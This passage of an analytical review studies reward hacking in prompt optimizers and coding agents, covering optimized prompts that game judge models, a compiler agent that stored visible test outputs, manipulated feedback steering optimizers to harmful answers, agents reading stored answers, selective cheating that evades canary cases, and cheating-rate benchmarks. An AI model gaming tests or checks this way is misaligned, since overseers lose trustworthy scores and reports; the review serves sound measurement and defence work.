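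### Removing the exploit

Researchers can test what an exploit contributes by editing it out of the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the parts of each winning prompt that described gaming. In general, gaming became less frequent, the proxy score fell and the true score rose.

This result is stronger evidence of an exploit than a high score alone. If a prompt had won by luck, we would not expect deleting one of its lines to both lower the proxy score and raise the true score. By contrast, removing the research agent's list of training answers made no clear difference to the score.

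Apart from the exploit, the optimized prompts often contained useful instructions. In Targeted Sycophancy, they often told the model to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals, which matched a part of the reward given for suggesting that the user talk to a human. Discarding the whole prompt because of the exploit would lose such instructions. Biddulph and Carroll also developed a method for removing lines that did not increase the reward, which made the exploit easier to see.

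Deleting the explicit description did not always fully stop the gaming. In one Hinted MMLU variant, the hint was a fake script that appeared to grade the model against a particular answer. A leftover line calling the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a leftover list of technical-sounding words encouraged the model to support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. A reviewer who looks only for instructions to cheat could approve both lines. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could handle such cases, since each search returns only one prompt to inspect.

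Reading the prompt also doesn't help if the model was already gaming the score before the search began. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the self-critique even under the starting prompt, so the optimizer had nothing to add. Biddulph and Carroll rewrote the request so that the model had to give as many objections as possible to each phrase, which made the starting behaviour more honest. A company that compares its old and new prompts would miss an exploit that was there from the start, because both prompts would produce it.

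Biddulph and Carroll also compared the optimized prompts with models they had trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. Where models often gamed the score, the prompts usually stated the strategy, while the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it less consistently. Biddulph and Carroll had chosen tasks where a model can game the score without reasoning about it first, so the comparison favours prompts. The difference would probably be smaller for coding tasks, where gaming usually takes some planning.

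In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, and a prompt search makes a few large changes, whereas training makes many small ones. This limits how much a prompt can raise a flawed score, but it gives a team little protection, because even a partly successful exploit can outscore the other prompts in the search and be selected.

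### A search for a worse prompt

Agrawal and colleagues tested how much damage a prompt can do. They reversed GEPA's reward so that the search kept prompts that made a model fail. The prompts could add distracting material but could not contradict the task or omit information needed to solve it. GEPA searched on problems from the 2022 to 2024 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and returned a single instruction to place before every problem.

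On the 30 problems from 2025, this instruction cut GPT-5 Mini's pass rate from 76% to 10%, over five attempts at each problem. Even if all five attempts at a problem had the same result, the standard error of the 66-point fall would be only about 10 points. The search had not used the 2025 problems, so a lucky selection set can't explain the fall either.

The search lowered exactly the number that Agrawal and colleagues wanted it to lower, so this is not a Goodhart failure of any type. The result shows how much one instruction can change a model's behaviour, even when the instruction looks harmless and leaves the task intact. When used to raise the score instead, GEPA increased GPT-4.1 Mini's pass rate on the same exam from 49% to 59%. The two results come from different models, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the general expectation that spoiling an answer is easier than improving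 one.

Agrawal and colleagues found that, under this instruction, most responses ended with the placeholder from the answer-format instructions instead of an answer. Such a response fails even if it contains a correct solution, so the model's ability to solve the problems may have fallen by much less than the 66-point drop in the pass rate. If somebody had run the same search to find out what makes a model reason badly, the result could have been misleading, because the search would have lowered the score through the format, which is causal Goodhart with the sign reversed.

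In that test, the people running the search wanted the harmful result, but an outsider may want one too. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that someone who manipulates the feedback can turn a prompt optimizer towards harmful answers. This is the clearest adversarial case in the strict sense, because the attacker has a separate goal and uses the optimizer to pursue it. The proposer may be following its instructions faithfully. The team would also learn little about this danger from the exploit base rate measured on clean feedback, since the attacker can choose what the proposer reads.

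### How common such flaws are

Planted flaws can't show how often ordinary scorers have flaws of the same kind. Suppose for simplicity that a scorer either has a large exploitable flaw or does not. Then

P(winner contains an exploit) = P(scorer has the flaw) × P(search finds and selects the exploit | the flaw is there).

Experiments with planted flaws guarantee that the scorer has a flaw, so they measure only how often a search exploits it. If a search exploits 90% of such flaws, 4.5% of searches end with an exploit when one scorer in 20 has a flaw, and 45% do when half of all scorers have one. The measured exploitation rate is probably too high as well, because researchers choose flaws that are large enough to study and test them on models that don't already game the score.

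A more general argument is that some flaw is always present. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that optimizing a compressed version of a complicated goal inevitably leads to gaming. Even if every judge model has flaws, many may be too small to affect the outcome of a noisy comparison between 20 prompts, or too obscure for a proposer to describe. The survey's argument also assumes strong optimization, which a small prompt search may not provide.

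Two papers had already found gaming in feedback loops where nobody had planted a flaw. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that revises its social media posts to attract more engagement. As the model built on its earlier posts, both engagement and toxicity rose. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a model revised essays in response to a judge model's ratings, and those ratings drifted away from human readers' ratings.

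Both results are closest to extremal Goodhart, if the score tracked quality reasonably well in the first drafts but poorly after repeated revision. They were early evidence that a few rounds of feedback can be enough to game a score, even without a large pool of candidates to select from. However, the models revised individual texts, and a flaw that raises one essay's score may not be expressible as a prompt that raises every essay's score. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the effects is mostly of historical interest.

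*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a field report on self-improving agents, found similar behaviour when the loop revises prompts. In one of its cases, a prompt adapted to the vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the report compares this case with both of the 2024 papers.

*PrefPO* (2026) tested prompts that two optimizers wrote for IFEval-Hard, a set of instruction-following tasks. A language model, deciding by majority vote, flagged prompts that seemed to game the evaluation criteria. It flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, which revises prompts using a model's written criticism, and 37% of those from PrefPO, which learns from pairwise comparisons. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts.

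The judge's flags on original prompts show that its labels are uncertain. One of these prompts requested startup ideas for developing regions and told the model to answer in English. The evaluation had no language criterion, so the judge treated this harmless instruction as a possible hack. If all the flags on original prompts were mistakes, and the judge wrongly flagged the same share of honest optimized prompts but missed no real gaming, the true gaming rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. The judge may have made more mistakes on optimized prompts, because instructions added by an optimizer give it more text to wrongly flag.

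A flagged prompt isn't necessarily an exploit in the sense used here, since an unnecessary restriction may not raise the score. The percentages describe prompts that came out of a search, so they reflect both what the proposers wrote and what selection kept. Even so, they make it unlikely that gaming appears only where researchers have planted a flaw. The large difference between TextGrad and PrefPO on the same tasks suggests that the rate depends on the optimizer as well as the scorer.

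## Exploits reported from production prompt loops

Prompt optimizers used in everyday work have also found flaws that nobody planted. The fullest account is *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi's report on several months of optimizing prompts for contract review, legal compliance and code quality.

### The loops and their test suites

Wahi used ten test suites. Two contract suites had 100 and 47 cases, seven compliance suites had 9 to 19 each, and a code suite had 54 directories of source files. In each round of the main loop, one model diagnoses the failures, another writes a patch to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the text of the patch. A program then re-runs the suite and keeps the patch if the pass rate on the training cases rises or stays the same. A simpler loop rewrites the instructions of a judge model that rates code, to bring its ratings closer to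 a set of reference scores.

A typical run had about five rounds, with about fifty across all runs. Wahi doesn't say how many edits came before each failure, but at this scale there were probably few.

### An empty rubric that won

In an early version of the judge loop, the optimizer replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the program that read its output silently entered a 3 out of 5 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the human scores were closer to 3 than to the old judge's 4s and 5s. The loop promoted the placeholder, and only a human audit caught it.

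This is extremal Goodhart. The error figure was a useful measure of the judge as long as the judge returned ratings, and the placeholder took the search outside those conditions. Causal Goodhart fits less well, because an empty rubric had never been a sign of good judging. Luck isn't the main explanation, since a constant 3 would do about as well on new directories with similar scores. But the 0.04 margin is small enough that luck may have decided this comparison.

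The exploit also needed a poor incumbent to win. In a later series of rounds, the judge's starting error was 0.67. If the reference scores were similar, always giving a score of 3 would have lost to that judge by about a quarter of a point.

A different default score would have prevented this exploit. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a Dropbox judge that rates how relevant a document is to a search query. The scorer treats unreadable responses as fully wrong, so an empty rubric would have come last. With the original prompt, the small model gemma-3-12b gave 358 unreadable responses out of 856. After a MIPROv2 search it gave nine, and the error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 46.9 to 17.3.

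A score that includes format failures can't show whether the judging itself got worse. If each unreadable response counts as an error of 100, these responses account for about 42 of the original 46.9 points, and the average error on the readable responses would have risen from about 9 to about 16. That rise may have occurred because the newly readable responses concerned harder documents. It is safer to report the format failure rate and the average error on readable responses separately.

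### A prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary

In one prompt loop for compliance checking, a judge model compared the agent's explanation of each violation with a human reviewer's. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with the same preamble, full of terms that made the judge more likely to pass it. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

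If these figures come from a single compliance suite, 23.1% must be 3 of 13 cases. The 80.0% can't come from 13 cases and may be 12 of 15, so the two rates probably cover different cases. Even so, chance alone would rarely produce a jump from 3 of 13 to 12 of 15.

This exploit is best labelled causal Goodhart. People who understand a violation tend to use the standard term for it, so vocabulary and understanding go together until a prompt demands the vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same pattern with answer length. The broken causal link explains more than the extremal label does, because even a few of the terms would have raised the score without improving the work, though the preamble could also be called extremal because no reviewer writes that way. Like the exploits of planted flaws, this one is adversarial only under the broader definition.

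In another case in Wahi's report, a judge of this kind failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The starting rate of 23.1% may therefore have been too low, and part of the jump may have made the score more accurate. Precision in finding defects doesn't measure how good the explanations are, so people would have to grade those written before and after the change to find out.

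Wahi concludes that an optimizer converges to whatever its judge accepts, not to the task. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this under controlled conditions in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They tuned prompts for Swiss law exam questions over six rounds, using either a lenient or a strict judge, then scored the results with both judges on 2,541 new questions. The gains, averaged over four models, were:

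| Judge used for tuning | Gain according to the lenient judge | Gain according to the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5.7 points | 6.7 points |
| Strict | 3.1 points | 4.2 points |

Prompts tuned with the lenient judge scored higher than the others even when the strict judge did the scoring, so most of the gain came from something that both judges reward. Prompts tuned with the strict judge lost about a quarter of their gain when the lenient judge scored them, and some contained instructions that suited only particular exam questions. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) likewise found that its prompts kept their lead over a rival method's when judges from other model families re-scored the answers.

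These results weaken the general claim without refuting Wahi's case. Elganayni and colleagues selected prompts on 240 questions with four answers each, which leaves much less room for luck than a suite of 17 cases. Different judges can also share a weakness. In the ten questions with the largest gains, every improved answer was longer than the original, although the answers also looked more methodical. A trick that both optimizers had learned would cancel out in the comparison between them.

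### A wrong label and a judge tuned on 15 directories

The program that loaded human reviews into the compliance suites marked a clause as acceptable if a particular string was missing, even when the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was therefore labeled "compliant". When the agent correctly reported the omission, the judge counted this as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

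This case belongs with regressional Goodhart, in the form where the scorer's error persists. It resembles the sorting judge that accepted "delivery" for returned parcels. The original prompt was ordinary and already ran into the error, so the search didn't have to reach anything unusual, and nobody had planted the label. As with Hinted MMLU, the fit is imperfect because the label penalised correct behaviour. In his framework paper, Wahi treats the case as a loss of capability, not as exploitation.

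More cases would have helped if wrong labels were rare, because the prompt without the tax rules would have failed all the correctly labelled tax cases and the edit would have lost. But if the loading program mislabelled most tax cases, a larger suite from the same source would have made the harmful edit win more reliably.

The last case looks more like ordinary noise. Wahi's loop tuned the code judge's instructions on 15 directories until the judge exactly matched 80% of the reference scores. On all 54 directories, the same instructions matched 51.9%. If the 54 include the original 15, the judge matched 12 of those 15 but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (Elsewhere the report gives the size of the tuning set as ten.)

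Fitting to a small sample is regressional Goodhart too, but selection luck may not explain the whole gap. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 1% of the time for a single set of instructions chosen in advance, and at most about 6% of the time for the best of six sets. The optimizer could also read the judge's mistakes on the 15 directories and write rules to fit them. Testing on fresh directories would expose this.

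Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so the drop may only mean that the judge agreed less with that model than with the engineers. If engineers also scored some of the 39, their scores would show how much of the drop was due to overfitting.

Wahi treats this case and the copied vocabulary as the same problem, an optimizer adapting to its grader. But they need different remedies, because new cases scored by the same judge would expose only the overfitting.

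### Whether the search climbs towards scorer errors

Wahi's central claim is that optimization "does not average out evaluator error, it performs gradient ascent on it." Gradient ascent would take several steps, with each edit building on the last and widening the gap between the score and the true goal. Alternatively, the evaluator may have had a few flaws that were easy to hit with a single edit, and most runs hit none of them.

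The reported exploits look more like easily found single edits than changes built up over many rounds. One edit emptied the rubric, another deleted the tax rules, and a third seems to have added the preamble. Wahi gives no series of scores in which an exploit grows from round to round.

He argues that nothing in the edit history pointed the optimizer to the judge's preference for keywords, but the diagnosing model receives the failed cases together with the judge's verdicts. If a judge fails explanations for lacking a standard phrase, a capable model can infer from a few of them that the phrase is required. The exploit probability would then rise suddenly after feedback, without first climbing gradually.

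A weaker version of the claim holds up well. The silent default of 3 was a bug that would have produced one wrong number in a single evaluation, but in a loop it determined which prompt the next round would have built on.

The loops that went well are weaker evidence than they seem. In a run on the 100-case suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. No safeguard intervened, and Wahi calls this the ordinary case. But the held-out gain is only two cases, and re-running an unchanged suite could move the result by one. The same judge marked both sets, so the similar gains are little evidence for or against exploits.

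In another series of six rounds, the code judge matched 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 of the 54 reference scores. Rewriting the rubric in rounds two to five did not improve agreement. In the last round, the judge had to give its reasoning before its score, and Wahi takes the gain as evidence that such structural constraints work better than advice. The gain is five directories over the previous round but only three over the first. Even if no directory got worse in the last round, five improvements out of five would happen by chance 3% of the time, before accounting for picking the best of six rounds.

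Rewriting a judge's rubric can help in other settings. In *SPLICE* (2026), iterative rewriting brought six judge models closer to human ratings, but picking the best of a batch of rewrites made them perform worse than they did with the hand-written rubric. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used GEPA to rewrite the prompts for judges of clinical notes. The new prompts changed the balance between missed errors and false alarms but made the judges no better at detecting omissions, so better instructions may help only when the model can already detect what it is asked to judge.

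Wahi's safeguards recorded 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds, but this is not an exploit rate. Six were ordinary bad edits that lowered the pass rate. Two broke a limit on examples, but the optimizer had never been given that limit. Three contained instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, and one involved stored answers, which some agents in early runs had found and read. The thirteenth was the empty rubric, which the loop had promoted. The count excludes the copied vocabulary and the deleted tax rules.

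All of this comes from one author, Wahi, who ran each measurement once, used models from a single unnamed family and can't release the system. Wahi picked the failures from work done for other purposes, doesn't say how many loops went well, and warns against inferring how common each failure is. The report is good evidence that a production loop can find an exploit within a few rounds, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

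Early experiments at Dropbox give some independent support. The optimizer copied keywords, usernames and phrases from the examples into its prompts, and some candidates changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. Wang and Meyerzon added instructions against both. The best GEPA prompt for one model then reduced the error from 8.83 to 4.86. Wang and Meyerzon don't say whether the optimizer had seen the examples used to measure those errors, so part of the improvement may be noise.

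### Which safeguards address which failure

The table shows what additional cases could do about each failure if the scorer and the source of the labels stayed the same.

| Failure | Type | Effect of more or fresh cases | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rubric | Extremal | Little | A check that rejects unreadable output |
| Copied vocabulary | Causal | None | People marking the explanations |
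| Deleted tax rules | Regressional (label error) | Helps if wrong labels are rare | Comparing labels with reviewers' comments |
| Judge tuned on 15 directories | Regressional (small sample) | Helps | New directories scored by engineers |

Wahi's protection against noise is the weakest part of his system. The program sets aside about a fifth of each suite and never shows those cases to the models that propose edits. In most suites large enough to split, the held-out set has only four to eight cases, so one case changes the score by 12 to 25 points. Suites with fewer than 20 cases, including all seven compliance suites, have no held-out set. Larger sets would need much more computation, because scoring uses nearly all of it. In the 100-case run, diagnosing, writing and reviewing the edit took about 15,000 tokens, while running the suite took about 45 million.

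Wahi also writes that held-out cases would catch blatant instances of the copied vocabulary. Catching them would also require an independent evaluator, as he recognizes in his framework paper.

Such an evaluator doesn't need many examples. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a program to search for a scoring metric that agrees with ten reference items, then audit the metric against items not used in the search. This can expose a metric that fits only its ten items, although noise is again a problem if the audit set is small.

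Mechanical checks require almost no resources. Wahi's program rejects a patch before the Teacher sees it if the patch adds more than one example, makes more than two edits to the instructions, adds an instruction to use outside tools or changes the declared output format. The Teacher can't overrule a rejection. The format check would probably have stopped the empty rubric, but the vocabulary prompt could pass all four checks.

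A check on the text of a prompt can also miss damage to its output. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran three optimizers with scores that ignored some of the prompt's own requirements. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but valid citations fell by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points. The new prompts made the model reason before giving its answer in the required format, and under a limit of 200 tokens many responses ended before the answer began. These failures disappeared when the limit was 1,024 tokens. Because a prompt can cause such failures while still declaring the same format, the check has to run on actual responses.

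Dropbox restricted the optimizer more tightly for its most important judge. People wrote short rules about the judge's mistakes, and the optimizer could only choose which ones to include. It could still pick a combination that scored well by chance, but it couldn't write its own preamble or delete the rubric.

Wahi acknowledges gaps in his own safeguards. The Teacher is a language model reading text written to win its approval, and it approved all six edits that later lowered a pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. When it rejects a patch, the optimizer can try up to three times with a record of the objections, so a patch accepted on the last attempt may only be better tailored to the Teacher. The scan for tool use catches only the phrasings on its list. Wahi also plants impossible cases, which an agent should pass only if it has seen the stored answer, but an agent that cheats selectively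 could fail those on purpose. He has no mechanical remedy for a judge that ranks a typing error above a serious breach, or for one that rejects a sound explanation because of its wording. The vocabulary prompt exploited the second weakness.

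## Exploits by coding agents as budget and capability vary

Coding agents are language models that write and run programs over many steps, and researchers have measured their exploits far more often than those of prompt optimizers. Their search is similar to prompt optimization. A model proposes a program, a test suite scores it, and the search keeps the best version, sometimes after only a few dozen steps. Researchers can write a second test suite that the agent never sees, which is easier than finding an independent way to check a judge model's opinion.

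In code search the candidate is the product itself, whereas a prompt is an instruction that has to work on many later inputs. A coding agent may also be able to read, run or even edit the tests, but a GEPA proposer with a separate selection set has access to neither the tasks used to pick the winning prompt nor the scorer's code.

### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging in size from a parser to an operating system kernel. The reference solutions for these two take about 1,500 and 110,000 lines of code. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests, which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine these features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The reference solutions pass both sets.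 *SpecBench* defines the gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

An outer search selects which version of the program the agent works on next. One strategy, Linear, refines a single version step by step and returns the last one. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE builds a tree of versions and extends the most promising one. Zhao and colleagues don't state how many steps the searches took. A tree search typically lasted two to four hours and most steps were limited to ten minutes, which is enough time for at least 12 to 24 steps.

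Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely, and no strategy was consistently safer. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores under all three strategies. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, running several other models, had its largest gap with AIDE.

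The gap was larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The trend can't be extended to prompts, because they have far less internal structure than a large program.

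More search did not close the gap, which was above zero from the first steps. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and clearly grew late in the search. It often grew among the worst tenth of runs too. With Autoresearch, the typical gap stayed fairly flat. Zhao and colleagues show these changes as curves and give no figures for individual steps.

A falling hidden score is a better sign of harm than a growing gap between the visible and hidden scores. The gap can also grow as programs improve, because a program that passes almost no tests has almost no gap. One early C compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. If honest work had raised both scores in proportion until the visible score was perfect, the hidden score would have reached 81%, and the gap would have grown from 10 points to 19.

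### How much of the gap is gaming

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but the programs they inspected suggest most of it is incomplete work. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together, or the program failed on unusual inputs. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts didn't share information about the tables. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately gaming the tests.

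Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision using a different test suite, and nobody optimized it on SpecBench's tests. It still passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of this gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which its developers' own suite had never covered. Some gap can therefore arise without any gaming, but the median gap for AIDE searches on the same task was 55 points, so those searches had further problems.

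The gap also differs from inflation in prompt search, which luck alone can produce. SpecBench's hidden tests are harder by design, and adding more single-feature tests would not remove the difference. Most of the gap resembles regressional Goodhart with a persistent error, because the visible tests do not detect some faults that ordinary programs have.

Zhao and colleagues showed agents some combination tests, which should help if the agents only lacked information about the combinations. The results were mixed. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

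In the compiler task, Codex produced an unmistakable exploit, a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same AIDE search had also found the working compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but discarded it for the exploit, which was almost certain to be selected with a lead of 44 points. This is extremal Goodhart, and here more search did do harm, because stopping earlier would have returned the working compiler. The equivalent in prompt search is a prompt that contains the answers, which works only if the proposer can see the selection tasks.

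### Kernel search over 100 steps

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues include an earlier study that varies the budget more directly. Three models tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each run one operation on a graphics chip. The search measured each kernel's speed in isolation, but the true goal was to train a whole model faster. Zhao and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel became faster but training did not. Hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

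They suggest that early steps capture most of the real gains and later ones increasingly exploit the score. But the measure would also rise if the search found more apparent improvements and the same share of them were false. Suppose three quarters fail to speed up training at every stage. If 35% of kernels show an apparent improvement after 10 steps and 77% do after 100, the measure rises from 26% to 58%. Comparing the share of apparent improvements that are false at each stage would distinguish the two explanations.

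The measure also counts failures that involve no exploit. If a kernel takes 1% of training time, even a large speed-up barely changes the total, and timing noise can determine whether training counts as faster. The study therefore shows how often the score improves without the goal improving, not the base rate of exploits. The same applies to its second set of tasks, ten algorithm problems from ALE-Bench, where 46.8% of results improved only on the visible test instances. Ordinary overfitting could explain much of that.

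Zhao and colleagues also had the models review their own search history for signs of gaming. When every new best score triggered a review, the gaming rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm problems.

### How often agents exploit a scorer unprompted

Gaming is easiest to measure when honest success is impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, then told agents to follow the specification. Any pass therefore shows an exploit. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing real software projects, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, which are shorter and self-contained.

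*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine current agents on difficult assignments with a shortcut available, such as another candidate's answer. Average cheating rates over ten kinds of work ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. An agent's rate in one kind of work did not reliably predict its rate in another. For example, GPT-6 Sol averaged 71.9% but never cheated on the software engineering tasks. In most categories, *CheatBench* counts opening the forbidden material as cheating whether or not it raises the score, so these are not quite exploit rates in the sense used here. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also plants shortcuts, in machine learning tasks, and its rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

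Agents also cheat in evaluations that were not designed to elicit cheating. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models 38 research tasks under ordinary instructions. The models gamed the scoring in 30.5% of runs on open-ended tasks, where the agent also controls parts of the evaluation, and in 2.9% of runs on tasks that asked for a specific program. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined attempted prohibited shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, which found that 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) had relied on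 cheating.

| Setting | What made cheating possible | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes to real software, GPT-5 | A test that contradicts the specification | 76% |
| Self-contained coding problems, GPT-5 | A test that contradicts the specification | 2.9% |
| Software engineering, nine current agents | An existing fix in the project's history | 0–68% |
| Machine learning tasks, seven agents | Planted shortcuts | 20.8–76.1% |
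| Open-ended research, 17 models | Loose scoring under the agent's influence | 30.5% |
| Research tasks that ask for a specific program, 17 models | Loose scoring | 2.9% |
| Cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 | Ordinary access to tools and systems | 14.1% |
| Successful Cybench runs | Published solutions, editable tests | 3.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, so someone optimizing prompts can't look up a single exploit rate for a model. When Phan and colleagues added a sentence telling agents to do their own work, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 47.4% to 4.2%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. When they replaced Muse Spark 1.3's usual harness with a general one, its rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Stricter instructions in ImpossibleBench cut GPT-5's rate on one set of tasks from 92% to 1%.

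METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on the same harness.

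### From one attempt to a whole search

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K roughly estimates the chance of at least one exploit in a search at such rates. The table uses 2.9% and 14.1% from the measurements above, and 0.6%, the lower end of the range in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which Zhao and colleagues cite.

| Chance of an exploit per proposal | 10 proposals | 50 proposals | 100 proposals |
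|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 6% | 26% | 45% |
| 2.9% | 25% | 77% | 95% |
| 14.1% | 78% | over 99% | over 99% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Each measured rate describes a complete agent session, which can involve dozens of actions, while a prompt proposal may be a single response. The table also treats proposals as independent, but evidence suggests that an agent's attempts at the same task are not. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on one set of tasks only from 33% to 38%, whereas ten independent chances of 33% would have given 98%. An agent that doesn't cheat on its first submission apparently rarely does so later on the same task.

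A rate averaged over many tasks is also a poor guide to a prompt search, which has only one scorer. Huang and colleagues found that the task explained much more of the variation in cheating than the model did. Suppose the 2.9% comes from one scorer in ten with a flaw that 29% of proposals exploit, while the other nine scorers have none. The chance of at least one exploit is then about 10% whether the search makes 10 proposals or 100. If a team has the flawed scorer, the chance is 97% after 10 proposals. Limiting the number of proposals would help very little with either kind of scorer, and the team would do better to find out which kind it has.

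### Why the rates may not carry over to prompts

Many coding exploits depend on access that a prompt proposer lacks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero. A proposer that can neither see the selection tasks nor change the scorer is in a similar position, although feedback may still reveal what a judge scores highly. The coding agents could also cheat directly on the task they were given, whereas a proposer has to write the exploit into a prompt that a different model must then follow on tasks the proposer hasn't seen.

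Other differences could make exploits more common in prompts. A judge model's scores can depend on tone, length and vocabulary in ways that a test suite's results do not, and a prompt can take advantage of this without breaking any rule. Training a model to leave test files alone may not teach it to avoid instructions that exploit a judge's preferences. The proposer may also fail to identify such an instruction as cheating, since asking for standard terminology is often good advice.

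Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers, while a misleading explanation in a single conversation may affect one. People can compare the prompt with earlier versions and undo the change, but if nobody reads the winning prompt, a low exploit rate could matter more for prompts than for individual coding tasks.

### Less need to cheat, more skill at it

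Stronger models may exploit scorers less because they can more often succeed honestly. In SpecBench, models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, scored almost the same as the others on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Exploit rates in BAITBENCH fell as the datasets grew, which the paper attributes to honest patterns becoming easier to fit. However, most of the gap between visible and hidden scores in SpecBench comes from incomplete work, so its trend mainly shows that stronger models write better software and is weak evidence about what they do when they notice a flaw.

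Stronger models are also better at finding flaws. In ImpossibleBench, where no task can be passed honestly, the more capable models generally cheated more. Phan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models on the same tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and less often acted on those they found. The newer models' higher exploit rates thus reflect both more skill at finding clues and more readiness to use them.

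Both effects can operate at once if exploits occur mainly where honest progress stalls. In the 51 runs where Huang and colleagues could locate the start of the gaming, the median start came 71% of the way through. This timing is consistent with that explanation but is weak evidence for it, because an agent also needs time to learn how the scoring works. In 27 of those runs, the gaming came after the agent observed something such as exposed answers.

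Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Breaking Bad* by altering a model's internal activity. They found a pattern that separates stories about tasks going badly from stories about tasks going well, and that grows stronger as a model's failures accumulate. On one impossible coding task, weakening this pattern in Qwen3.6-27B cut cheating from 97% to 39%. The model still recognized that the tests were impossible but tried honest fixes for longer. On another task, strengthening the pattern raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

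The other two models fit this account less well. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern did not distinguish runs that cheated from runs that failed without cheating. Most of the Gemma runs that cheated on a CheatBench task did so after at most one rejection, so a long series of failures could not have been the cause. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because agents reached the contradictory test sooner.

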